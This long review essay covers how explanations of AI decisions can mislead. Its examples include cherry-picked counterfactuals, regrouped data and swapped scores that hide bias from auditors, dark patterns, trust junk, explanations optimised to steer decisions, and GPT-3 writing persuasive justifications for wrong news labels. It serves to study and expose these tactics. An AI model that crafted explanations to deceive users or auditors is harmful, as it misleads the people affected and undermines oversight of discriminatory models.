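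Counterfactuals are especially easy to select from because several usually hold at once. Asking for the smallest change still leaves a choice, because the size of a change depends on how the software compares, say, £1,000 of income with a year of employment. In one example from Goethals and colleagues, eight versions of counterfactual software explained the same refusal of credit in an Australian dataset. One version changed only the entry for a bank account, while another changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. A lender could therefore keep sex out of the refusal letter by choosing different software.

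The most obvious motive Goethals and colleagues give for manipulating explanations is to avoid liability. A lender might hide discrimination, and a maker of self-driving cars might pick the explanation that attributes an accident to the weather or another driver. But a provider can gain from selecting explanations even when it has nothing to hide. A job applicant might be told that knowing the programming language Python would have won them an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. An insurer could favour explanations that point towards cheaper treatments, and a campaigner for stricter language tests could take a model of immigrants' integration and quote only the factors that support such tests.

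The provider could also discriminate through the explanations alone. Suppose a lender refuses two applicants with identical finances, and either could have got the loan by borrowing £1,000 less or by earning £15,000 more. If the lender tells applicants it favours only about the first option and everyone else only about the second, both explanations are true and the model treats the two applicants identically, so an audit of the model would not detect the discrimination.

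Choosing which explanation to give becomes a problem when the person choosing wants something different from the person reading. Otherwise, having several explanations can be useful. A developer looking for faults can learn from more than one, and Anna would learn more from a letter that gave both of her counterfactuals than from a letter that gave only one.

### Regrouping the data and reshuffling the scores

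Attributions also depend on how people prepare the data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed how they recorded age without changing the model or SHAP. For one person in US census data, age was the most important reason for an unfavourable prediction. After they sorted ages into 12 ranges and used a typical age for each, age dropped to fifth, but the prediction stayed the same.

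SHAP attributes little to a feature whose value is ordinary, so grouping values can reduce the importance it assigns to a feature. If being 30 is unusual among a lender's customers, for example, recording the age as "under 50" can make it look ordinary. When Hwang and colleagues merged white people with either Black or Asian people, the importance of race could fall to nearly zero. An analyst might group ages or merge small categories for good reasons, so grouping alone does not reveal an intention to deceive. Hwang and colleagues also describe an earlier attack in which a company makes a protected feature appear less important by choosing the people with whom SHAP compares an applicant.

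A cruder approach is to falsify the model's outputs. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes a manipulator who controls the records of a model's scores and knows each person's group. The manipulator keeps the same set of scores but swaps some of them between people. In data on diabetes risk, one version of this reduced the gap between men and women from 47 percentage points to 4. SHAP's score for gender fell to roughly zero in the one model for which the paper reports it.

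This attack needs no access to the model's workings, but the evidence for it is thin. The diabetes dataset has 520 patients, and only a fifth of them were in the test. On German credit records, several versions widened the gap, from 6 points to as much as 14. If the company kept using the original scores for its decisions, the auditor would also be analysing false records, and comparing them with the actual decisions could reveal this.

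### Access, motive and effects on people

The manipulations differ in what they require, and therefore in who could carry them out:

| What the manipulator changes | What the manipulator must control | Who might have a motive |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its design or training | A developer or lender facing an audit |
| An image | The image, plus a copy of the network | An outsider who wants to misdirect a doctor |
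| The search for a counterfactual | The model and the applications | A lender that prefers one group |
| The method, settings or data groups | Only the process of explanation | Any company that sends out explanations |
| The reported scores | The records and each person's group | A company or contractor that supplies data to an auditor |

Selecting an explanation is probably the most practical of these methods. It takes little technical skill, doesn't reduce the model's accuracy and involves no false statement, and the company can defend its choice as a matter of taste. Disguising or retraining a model takes more work and leaves evidence in the model, though only an investigator with access to the model could find it.

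The evidence that these manipulations work comes mainly from computational measures. Slack and colleagues counted how often race came first in a ranking, and Heo and colleagues set their own thresholds for when a map counted as false. Dombrowski and colleagues compared images and maps using numerical similarity scores and visual inspection. These results show that the attributions changed, but not that a loan officer or a radiologist would have believed them. Goethals and colleagues describe scenarios but don't test them on users.

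Hiding a feature can change people's judgement, as it did for the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment. But those students read short rules that appeared to describe the whole model. A bar chart of SHAP scores describes a model less explicitly, and a reader might find a missing bar for race less reassuring than a complete set of rules that never mentions race.

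## Design choices that win unearned trust

An explanation can lead readers to trust a model more than they should, even when nobody has tampered with the model, the scores or the data. Readers respond to how much detail the explanation gives, whether it uses numbers or words, and how easily they can compare groups.

### Robots that explained themselves in numbers

*Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) illustrates these unintended harms with an earlier experiment by Ehsan and others. Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped under a dome, relying on a robot to fetch food across rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that took identical actions. One robot gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

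The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each available action was. They show which action the robot rates highest but not why. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were. The researchers had included this robot only as a baseline.

The numbers impressed people with and without a background in AI, for different reasons. Those with an AI background associated mathematics with logical thinking, and they rated this robot more intelligent even though they found it the hardest to understand. Many also thought they could act on the numbers later, although Q-values would not have shown the cause of a failure. People without an AI background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. They showed no interest in using the numbers to correct it.

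Since the robots behaved identically, any difference in how intelligent they seemed must have come from their explanations. But participants could not control or overrule the robots, so the experiment measured their impressions of the robots, not their reliance on them. Ehsan and Riedl also draw mainly on participants' comments, which show how people reasoned but not how common each line of reasoning was.

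### Dark patterns of explanation

A dark pattern would exploit such reactions on purpose. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, took five categories of deceptive interface design and imagined how each could apply to explanations:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Nagging | Clicking "Why was this recommended to me?" opens the explanation and also the advertiser's page |
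| Obstruction | The explanation runs to many pages of technical language |
| Sneaking | A shop "explains" a recommendation by promoting more products |
| Interface interference | Opening the explanation for a hotel offer starts a countdown on the price |
| Forced action | A shop reveals its reasons only after the customer has placed an order |

Most of the dark patterns that Chromik and colleagues describe would put people off reading explanations, but some could give them false beliefs. For example, a system that lists only the "most important" factors could use the ranking to leave out sensitive ones, such as relationship status. Chromik and colleagues also count an overlong explanation as a dark pattern, though they acknowledge that this creates a problem for designers when a model has hundreds of inputs. Listing them all overwhelms the user, while listing a few gives a skewed picture.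 Whether an explanation's length makes it a dark pattern therefore depends on the designer's purpose.

### A designer who learns of a pitfall

Suppose a designer acting in good faith adds a panel of unlabelled scores to a lender's software. A later test shows that loan officers trust the model more but catch no more of its errors. The designer keeps the panel because more branches have started using the software.

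The panel began as a pitfall. Once the designer knows that it misleads officers and keeps it for the company's benefit, it fits Chromik and colleagues' description of an interface that purposefully deceives users for somebody else's gain, even though the screen is the same. Ehsan and Riedl would probably agree, since they write that pitfalls become dark patterns when someone sets them intentionally, and that intent can also emerge from incentives that favor growth and adoption over responsible stewardship.

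Ehsan and Riedl warn that incentives to put adoption first can cause pitfalls as well as dark patterns, so the incentive doesn't separate the two. Knowledge seems a better test. A team that is under pressure to increase adoption and never checks its panel has created a pitfall, perhaps negligently, while a team that keeps the panel after seeing the test results is using a dark pattern. This test rewards companies for not checking, but Ehsan and Riedl guard against that by refusing to treat a lack of intent as an excuse, much as Massachusetts did in its case against the student loan company Earnest.

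Advertising could strengthen the financial incentives. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) propose a platform on which advertisers would bid to appear beside explanations of decisions about loans, jobs and education. They foresee "spam explanations", in which a provider includes unnecessary factors to make the explanation worth more to advertisers. A designer who learned that these factors confused applicants would lose revenue by removing them.

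### Trust junk

Extra detail can also make a bad model look better. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* (2024), Wall, Matzen and colleagues coined the term *trust junk* for a visualisation used to increase trust although it has no meaningful connection to the model or its data. They reviewed 65 papers and identified nine common claims about what affects trust in AI systems, covering factors such as high stated accuracy, information about who built the system, more views of the data, attractive design and interactivity. They compare these factors to knobs that designers can turn up too far. The evidence on several of them conflicts. For instance, interactivity increased trust in some experiments but reduced it in another, perhaps because users became more aware of the system's errors.

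Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether design choices could win unearned trust for a plainly unfair model. Using records of 20,000 people who took the US bar exam, they built a model that predicts failure for every Black man and a pass for everyone else. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

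The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass, with one of three displays to help them:

- The baseline group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model.
- The second group (27 people) also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The third group (28 people) saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

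People shown the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the baseline group. The reported test statistics imply that the choice of display accounted for about 14% of the variation in agreement, and about 11% of the variation in both trust and how often people followed wrong predictions.

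The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. On a seven-point scale, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 and the other two groups at 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly on gender bias, bias in general or ethics. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Three participants in the whole experiment partly worked out what the model relied on, and nobody worked it out fully.

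Everything in the displays was accurate, but Correll and colleagues deliberately cherry-picked some of it. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model would have failed every Black man among them. The experiment therefore shows that a display of true statements can win support for a discriminatory model, but it does not separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of omitting those predictions.

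Ordinary detail may have a similar effect on trust. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, discuss an experiment in which 32 people read short or detailed descriptions of the data used to train AI systems. The detailed versions took more mental effort, but people preferred them, trusted the systems more and felt they understood the systems better. Anik and Bunt could not establish whether understanding had actually improved, because participants asked to list each system's strengths and weaknesses drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information.

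### How charts affect perceived bias

The format of a display can affect people's choices even when its content stays the same. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,326 people repeatedly chose between two investment models. The fair model might return 50% to both men and women, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women, a higher average. People chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when the returns were shown as text, but only 34.8% of the time with bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to calculate the gap between men and women, while bars draw attention to the largest value.

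This result may not hold generally. In a second experiment, 410 people saw eight wordings and four styles of bar chart, and the bar charts did slightly better than the wordings, at 42.7% against 41.0%. Gaba and colleagues argue the two experiments are not comparable because the second covered fewer levels of bias. They report the reversal as statistically significant, but they tested thousands of resampled averages instead of the 410 people, so the difference could easily be noise. The choices also reflect both perception and preference, since someone may notice the bias and still want the higher return.

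Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, measured understanding, perceived bias and trust separately. Their 818 participants, mostly non-experts, saw explanations of a model that recommended whether to approve loans. People who understood a biased model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias. Three controlled comparisons then tested whether changes to the display or the model caused such differences. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

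| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each feature's effect as an explicit value | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is worrying because the complex display raised trust without making the model any less biased. It added plots showing how the output would change with each feature, and its effect on trust was almost half that of making the model fairer. These effects are small, and the participants were answering survey questions about hypothetical loans. But a company could get a similar effect at very little cost, perhaps by accident if it added the plots to be helpful.

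### Explanations optimised to steer people

A designer doesn't have to guess which display will work. Li and Yin trained a model to predict how people respond to explanations, then used it to choose the explanations, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Their method has three steps:

1. Record people's decisions after they have seen a case, an AI recommendation and a score for each feature.
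2. Train a small neural network to predict those decisions.
3. Adjust the scores until the network predicts that a person will make the decision the manipulator wants.

In symbols, the third step looks for the scores e′ that minimise

L(H(x, y, e′), t), subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(y)

Here x is the case, y is the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), and t is the target decision. H is the network's prediction of what the person will do, and L measures how far that prediction is from the target. The condition after the comma requires the scores to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it.

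This leaves plenty of room for manipulation. Suppose a lender's AI recommends approval, and the accurate scores are +3 for income, +1 for savings and −2 for a recent change of job. A manipulator who wants loan officers to refuse the loan could show +1, +1.5 and −2.4 instead. The total is still just above zero, but the largest score now counts against the applicant. Li and Yin's method starts from random numbers rather than the accurate scores and needs no access to the AI model, so the finished explanation reflects the direction of the AI's recommendation but nothing about how the AI reached it.

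Researchers trained neural networks on decisions by 272 people across four tasks: guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000, predicting reoffending, spotting biased text and spotting toxic text. The networks predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. Another 1,189 people then did the same tasks with either ordinary LIME or SHAP scores or manipulated ones.

In the harmful version, the scores pushed people towards judging that men had high incomes and women did not, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin measured unfairness by the gaps between groups in false positives (wrongly saying yes) and false negatives (wrongly saying no). The manipulated scores significantly widened the false positive gap for income and reoffending, and the false negative gap for biased text. The evidence for toxic text was only marginal.

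In the benign version, a separate method used the AI's recommendation and people's independent judgements to estimate which decision was most likely to be correct, and that decision was the target. Accuracy improved significantly on three of the four tasks. On toxic text, people were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary scores.

Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and satisfying as the ordinary ones, whether the manipulation was meant to be harmful or benign. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. The ratings are consistent with that conclusion, but they do not directly test whether people can recognise a false explanation.

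### Whether explanations should persuade

The benign results support an argument for persuasive explanations. People who reject good advice make avoidable mistakes. A doctor who ignores a correct warning, for example, may harm a patient. If an AI system is usually right, an explanation that makes people more willing to follow it can improve their decisions, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice. Wall and colleagues also say that trust junk may have a positive role, much as decoration can make a chart easier to remember.

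Persuasive explanations can improve a user's decisions overall if the model's advice is good enough. Explanations raised the loan officer's acceptance of right decisions from 60% to 80% and of wrong ones from 40% to 63%. Suppose that rejecting a wrong decision always leads her to the right one. If the model is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, the explanations increase the number she gets right from 600 to 757. If the model is right in only half the cases, that number falls from 600 to 585. Someone therefore has to establish how accurate the model is without relying on her judgement.

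But the same argument would justify removing the officer, because accepting every decision would get 900 cases right. Lenders employ reviewers partly to catch the 100 wrong decisions, and she now lets 63 of those through instead of 40. An average also may not show who the errors harm. Correll and colleagues' bar exam model is right often enough that persuading people to accept its predictions looks worthwhile, but everyone it wrongly fails is a Black man.

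A further objection is that the person being persuaded can't tell whether the technique is being used for harmful or benign ends. Li and Yin used it for both, and participants did not distinguish between the two in their ratings. Anyone who wants to contest a decision also needs to know its actual basis, which optimised scores don't provide even when they lead to a better decision.

Benign steering may not need false scores. If the software can work out a better answer than the AI's recommendation, it could show that answer and state how often it has been right. People might follow it less readily (Li and Yin did not test this), but they would at least know what they were being asked to trust. These objections apply to explanations that designers choose for their effect on acceptance, without regard to whether they are accurate or what they leave out. Presenting true and relevant reasons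 clearly is also a form of persuasion, but the objections hardly apply to it.

### Remedies

Of the several methods researchers have tested for preventing unearned trust, the most promising is to show the size and direction of each feature's effect explicitly. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, this improved understanding and lowered trust in a biased model.

Direct warnings can have a larger effect, whether or not they are true. In a third experiment by Gaba and colleagues, 209 participants chose the fair investment model 38.0% of the time without a warning and 54.2% of the time when a label called the biased model unfair. When the researchers put the same label on the fair model, participants chose it only 25.4% of the time, even though the chart beside the label showed equal returns for men and women. The value of a label therefore depends on who places it. General caveats are less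 promising. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed law students a misleading explanation of a bail model with such a caveat, and most trusted the model anyway. However, the study had no comparison group that saw no caveat, so we can't tell whether the caveat had any effect.

In an experiment that Anik and Bunt discuss, hiding details until the user asks for them (progressive disclosure) did not reliably reduce mental effort and had no meaningful effect on trust.

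Other proposals have not been tested as remedies for pitfalls. People tend to accept explanations uncritically when reading them takes no effort, so Ehsan and Riedl recommend designs that prompt reflection, for instance by asking users what would happen if an input were different. They also suggest training designers and users to recognise pitfalls. Anik and Bunt propose labels that state what an explanation cannot show, such as whether an individual prediction is fair. They also propose reviews before release to look for likely pitfalls.

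Reflection may well help, but effort alone is probably not enough. The detailed descriptions of training data took more effort and still increased trust, and the participants with an AI background had reasons for overrating the robot that displayed numbers. A test of these proposals would also need to include a good model, because a design that made people suspicious of everything would look successful with a biased model but would also lead them to reject sound advice. Kaufman and colleagues provide part of such a test, since people who saw their clearest display trusted the fairer model more than the biased one.

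## Whether empty and random explanations raise trust

If placebic (empty) explanations or randomly chosen highlights raise trust, a company can gain trust without explaining anything, and an experiment in which explanations raised trust doesn't show that anyone used their content.

### The copy-machine experiment

The idea that an empty reason can persuade is older than explainable AI. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, reported an experiment on 120 people at a university copying machine in New York. Just before each person paid, an experimenter asked to use the machine first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the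 experimenter had more.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, and that they examine the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. If the same holds for AI, empty explanations should raise trust when little is at stake but not when a lot is.

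Later writers mostly quote the small-favour results, and the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to this in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one. The gap between no reason and an empty reason is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, while for small favours alone it is 33 points, with a standard error of 14. But under the theory, empty reasons should also work better for small favours than for large ones, and that difference is 33 points with a standard error of 19, so it could easily be chance.

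Folkes ran more copying-machine experiments for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), and two of them, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. In another, fewer people gave way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they must have listened to the reason. Gelman points out that this was only a partial replication, because Folkes changed the wording and conditions. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which may well be true but is a much weaker claim than the popular one that any reason will do.

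### A nutrition app and a mathematics website

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran what they believed was the first test of this effect with software. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, in which the app asked for details such as age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw real explanations, which described what the app calculated and how certain each recommendation was.

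The placebic and real explanations received similar median trust ratings, and both usually rated higher than no explanation. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the real group. Eight of the ten people who saw placebic explanations agreed that these made the algorithm easier to understand.

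Participants chose meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did.

With only ten people per group, a split as uneven as zero against four would turn up about 9% of the time even if placebic explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch. The placebic text was also not entirely empty. It gave an empty reason for the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", but it also promised that the recommended meal would give people the best result. Participants mentioned that promise when they explained their choices, and the four who picked the salad may have been responding to it.

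A similar experiment with teenagers had a different result. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied 37 students aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommended mathematics exercises. The placebo explanation was that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The real explanation gave an estimate of how many attempts the student would need, along with the number of attempts other students had needed.

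On a combined measure of trust, the real explanation scored higher than both the placebo and no explanation. The placebo didn't differ significantly from no explanation on any measure of trust, and the site's median ratings for competence and integrity were lowest with the placebo. Several students noticed that the placebo contained no real information, although one wrote that they trusted the algorithm because the site attributed the recommendation to it.

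Yet students who saw the placebo accepted more of the recommended exercises than those who saw no explanation. In a random pair with one student from each group, there was about a 73% chance that the student who saw the placebo had accepted more. The placebo seems to have affected reliance without affecting reported trust. But this result only just reached significance on a one-sided test, with 12 students in one group and 13 in the other, and accepting an unsuitable exercise does a student very little harm.

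Eiband and colleagues suggested that an app could use placebic explanations until it had enough data for real ones. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because it might make a site seem less honest. Their evidence is weak, since the drop in perceived integrity was not significant, but an app could instead tell new users that it doesn't have enough data yet.

### Random highlights and odd ones

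Two experiments from 2019 found that meaningless explanations could lower trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed responses from 286 people who judged whether tweets were offensive. Each person saw the answers of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Each tweet was shown with highlights on the four words that had driven the classifier's answer, with highlights on four random words, or with no highlights. The table gives the average scores on a trust questionnaire.

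| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Neither kind of highlight raised reported trust at any level of accuracy. Random highlights lowered it for the 76% classifier, and both kinds lowered it for the 97% one. The classifier's accuracy affected reported trust more than the highlights did.

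People who saw highlights reported less trust in the 97%-accurate classifier in the questionnaire but followed more of its mistakes. Participants first labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again with the classifier's answers in view. When this classifier mislabelled a tweet that someone had labelled correctly, people switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. However, the classifier made only about one mistake per person, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

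For *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 pictures that a program had supposedly labelled as cats or dogs. One group saw boxes around features people would use to tell the animals apart, such as ears and snouts. A second group saw boxes around the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and a third saw no boxes. The students then predicted whether the program would label 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its overall accuracy.

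The program was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the rest. At both levels, students who saw the odd boxes underestimated its accuracy, though they had seen it give as many right answers as the other students had. Students who saw sensible boxes did not give higher estimates than those who saw no boxes.

A box around a patch of grass indicates that the program recognised a dog by the grass, which looks like a bad way to recognise a dog. The box is therefore not an empty explanation, although Ooge and colleagues describe this as a placebo experiment whose results conflict with those from the nutrition app. The only fault a user can find with "because the algorithm calculated it" is that it gives no reason.

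### The Eurovision experiment

In the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who saw bogus explanations seemed to follow the AI less but trust it more, though both findings are weaker than they sound.

Of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations, seven switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, so the explanations made no difference to how often people followed the AI.

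On a scale from −2 to 2, the median trust score was −0.22 for the 15 people with explanations and −0.55 for the 16 without. Both groups leaned towards distrust, which was reasonable because the AI was right only half the time. The samples are small, and people who stay to fill in an optional questionnaire may differ from those who leave. The experiment provides no good evidence that bogus explanations raise trust, and no sign that they lower it.

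### Implausibility or unfaithfulness

These results may differ because people lose trust when an explanation looks wrong, whether or not it is faithful. A box around some grass would then lower trust even if a real model had relied on the grass, while a fluent but made-up explanation would not lower it.

The cat and dog experiment fits this best. It used no real classifier. The researchers chose the answers and drew the boxes by hand, so neither set of boxes was more faithful than the other, and only how sensible they looked could have made the difference. Nourani and colleagues similarly warn that an odd-looking explanation may accurately describe a model.

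The Eurovision experiment is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, and nobody remarked on this, even though participants knew the AI had only the artist, country and lyrics to go on.

The results for the tweets are harder to explain. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones did not, as the theory predicts. But random highlights are odd as well as unfaithful, so people could have been reacting to either. With the 97% classifier, faithful highlights lowered trust as much as random ones did. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even the faithful highlights clashed with how people expect a decision to be made, because a classifier can rely on words that no person would choose. But then the faithful highlights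 for the 76% classifier should have lowered trust too. Those highlights may have looked more sensible, since that classifier was a different kind of model and the researchers chose its highlights by a different method, but this is a guess because nobody asked participants how plausible the highlights looked. The results for the 3% classifier are not very informative, because people already distrusted it so much that a bad explanation could hardly lower their trust further.

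Implausibility also can't explain why an empty explanation would raise trust. It can explain why "because the algorithm calculated it" doesn't lower trust. But if the nutrition app's higher ratings are real, they must have another cause, such as a script like the one Langer and colleagues proposed.

A proper test would compare sensible and odd explanations, with faithful and unfaithful versions of each. None of these experiments did this, or asked people directly to pick out the unfaithful explanations. Until someone runs such a test on a large enough group, we can say only that the theory fits one experiment well and is compatible with most of the others.

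### Larger and newer experiments

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports the largest of the newer placebo experiments. In it, 189 people worked out the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. In a practice round, everyone saw the right answer after each attempt. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw a placebic explanation, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group instead saw a useful explanation, for instance that people who will live a long time should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

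In a test without explanations, the average error was 2.9 years for people who had seen no explanations before, 3.1 for the placebic group and 2.5 for the group that had seen useful ones. The useful group did clearly better than the placebic group, which did no better than people who had seen none. But the two groups that had seen explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI, so a developer who asked only about satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the useful version.

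However, the group given empty (placebic) explanations was no more satisfied with the practice round than the group given none. In an earlier paper, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers had set out to show that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false would raise satisfaction over giving none. The pension experiment does not support that. The experiment also measured satisfaction, not trust, and its explanations taught people how to do a task instead of telling them why an AI had made a decision.

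Shymanski and colleagues also summarise other placebo experiments, which had mixed results. Pias and others (2024) found that placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. Liu (2021) found that they increased trust only if people believed that the explanation came from a human. Similarly, Lee and others (2022) found that an empty reason made human online moderators seem less biased but did not have this effect for AI moderators. People may therefore follow the copying-machine script, if it exists, less when the reason comes from a machine than when it comes from a person.

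Another recent experiment suggests people can be swayed by explanations they have barely read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their minds. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. Yet for people with no experience of AI, a written explanation raised the odds of switching to the AI's answer about 6.5-fold compared with no explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, these people switched 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. Highlights with the same kind of information had no clear effect.

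The experiment had no placebo explanation, so it did not test whether the presence of text alone caused the effect. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer and participants had little reason to read on. The researchers also tested the written explanations in a later round than the highlights and the condition without explanations, and they had replaced the AI in between, so some of the difference may come from the change of system.

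*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included a placebo, but its readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for non-experts. Written explanations of energy forecasts did not improve the language models' accuracy on any of five tasks but raised their stated confidence. The placebo showed that this increase came from the presence of text, not its content. It is not known whether people would react the same way.

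### Why explanation studies need a placebo

Most experiments compare a real explanation with none. Any difference between the two has two parts:

real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

A placebo explanation helps separate the effect of seeing something that looks like an explanation from the effect of its content. In the nutrition app experiment, two people trusted the algorithm without an explanation, nine with the placebo, and ten with the real explanation. On the mathematics website, the placebo brought no significant gain in trust, so the content of the real explanation probably accounted for most of the increase. Without a placebo group, both experiments would have shown only that explanations raised trust, which is why Eiband and colleagues recommended adding one. Ooge and colleagues add that a placebo shows how closely people read explanations and how much detail they want.

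Random highlights are a poor substitute for a placebo. With the 76% tweet classifier, faithful highlights scored 0.4 points higher than random ones but the same as no highlights, because the random highlights had put people off. Shymanski and colleagues likewise treat random and false explanations as a separate category that generally makes a bad baseline.

A good placebo explanation is hard to write. It should match the real explanation in length, layout and tone, and it shouldn't include any assurance that the advice is good. Careful readers can see that "because the algorithm calculated it" is empty, as some of the teenagers did, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't tell a dummy pill from a real one. An explanation borrowed from another case would be harder to spot, but it might contradict the case at hand and look implausible.

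Studies also need larger groups than they have usually had. Shymanski and colleagues asked people how much the AI's explanations had helped them understand, and the useful explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the placebic ones. With 63 people per group, they could not tell whether this difference was real. An experiment would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Only ten people per group tried the nutrition app.

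## Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

A language model's explanation can be far more persuasive than an empty explanation or random highlights, because the model can write a fluent, specific argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Researchers have tested the effect of such arguments by choosing an answer, having a model justify it, and showing people the justification.

These experiments mostly vary whether the answer is right, not whether the explanation is faithful. An explanation that a model writes for an answer somebody else picked doesn't describe how the model reached that answer, even if the answer is right and every sentence of the explanation is true.

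### Wrong labels on news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested 589 people in the United States on true and false news headlines. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could change each rating after seeing an AI's verdict. Some people saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason for it. The labels were sometimes wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

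GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because". Each headline therefore had one explanation supporting the correct label and one supporting the wrong label. Danry and colleagues call the second kind deceptive, regardless of intent. They kept only the most relevant and least repetitive explanations, so the experiment tested GPT-3's better explanations.

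Adding up the terms in their statistical model gives these average ratings after people had seen the verdict:

| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong labels caused most of the shift in belief. Compared with correct labels, they raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding explanations moved belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, which was enough to make false headlines more believable than true ones. People who saw only the wrong labels still found true headlines slightly more believable.

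The paper reports larger figures for the added effect of explanations, 0.32 for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones. These are interaction terms, which compare the effect of explanations between conditions, so they overstate how much the explanations changed people's beliefs.

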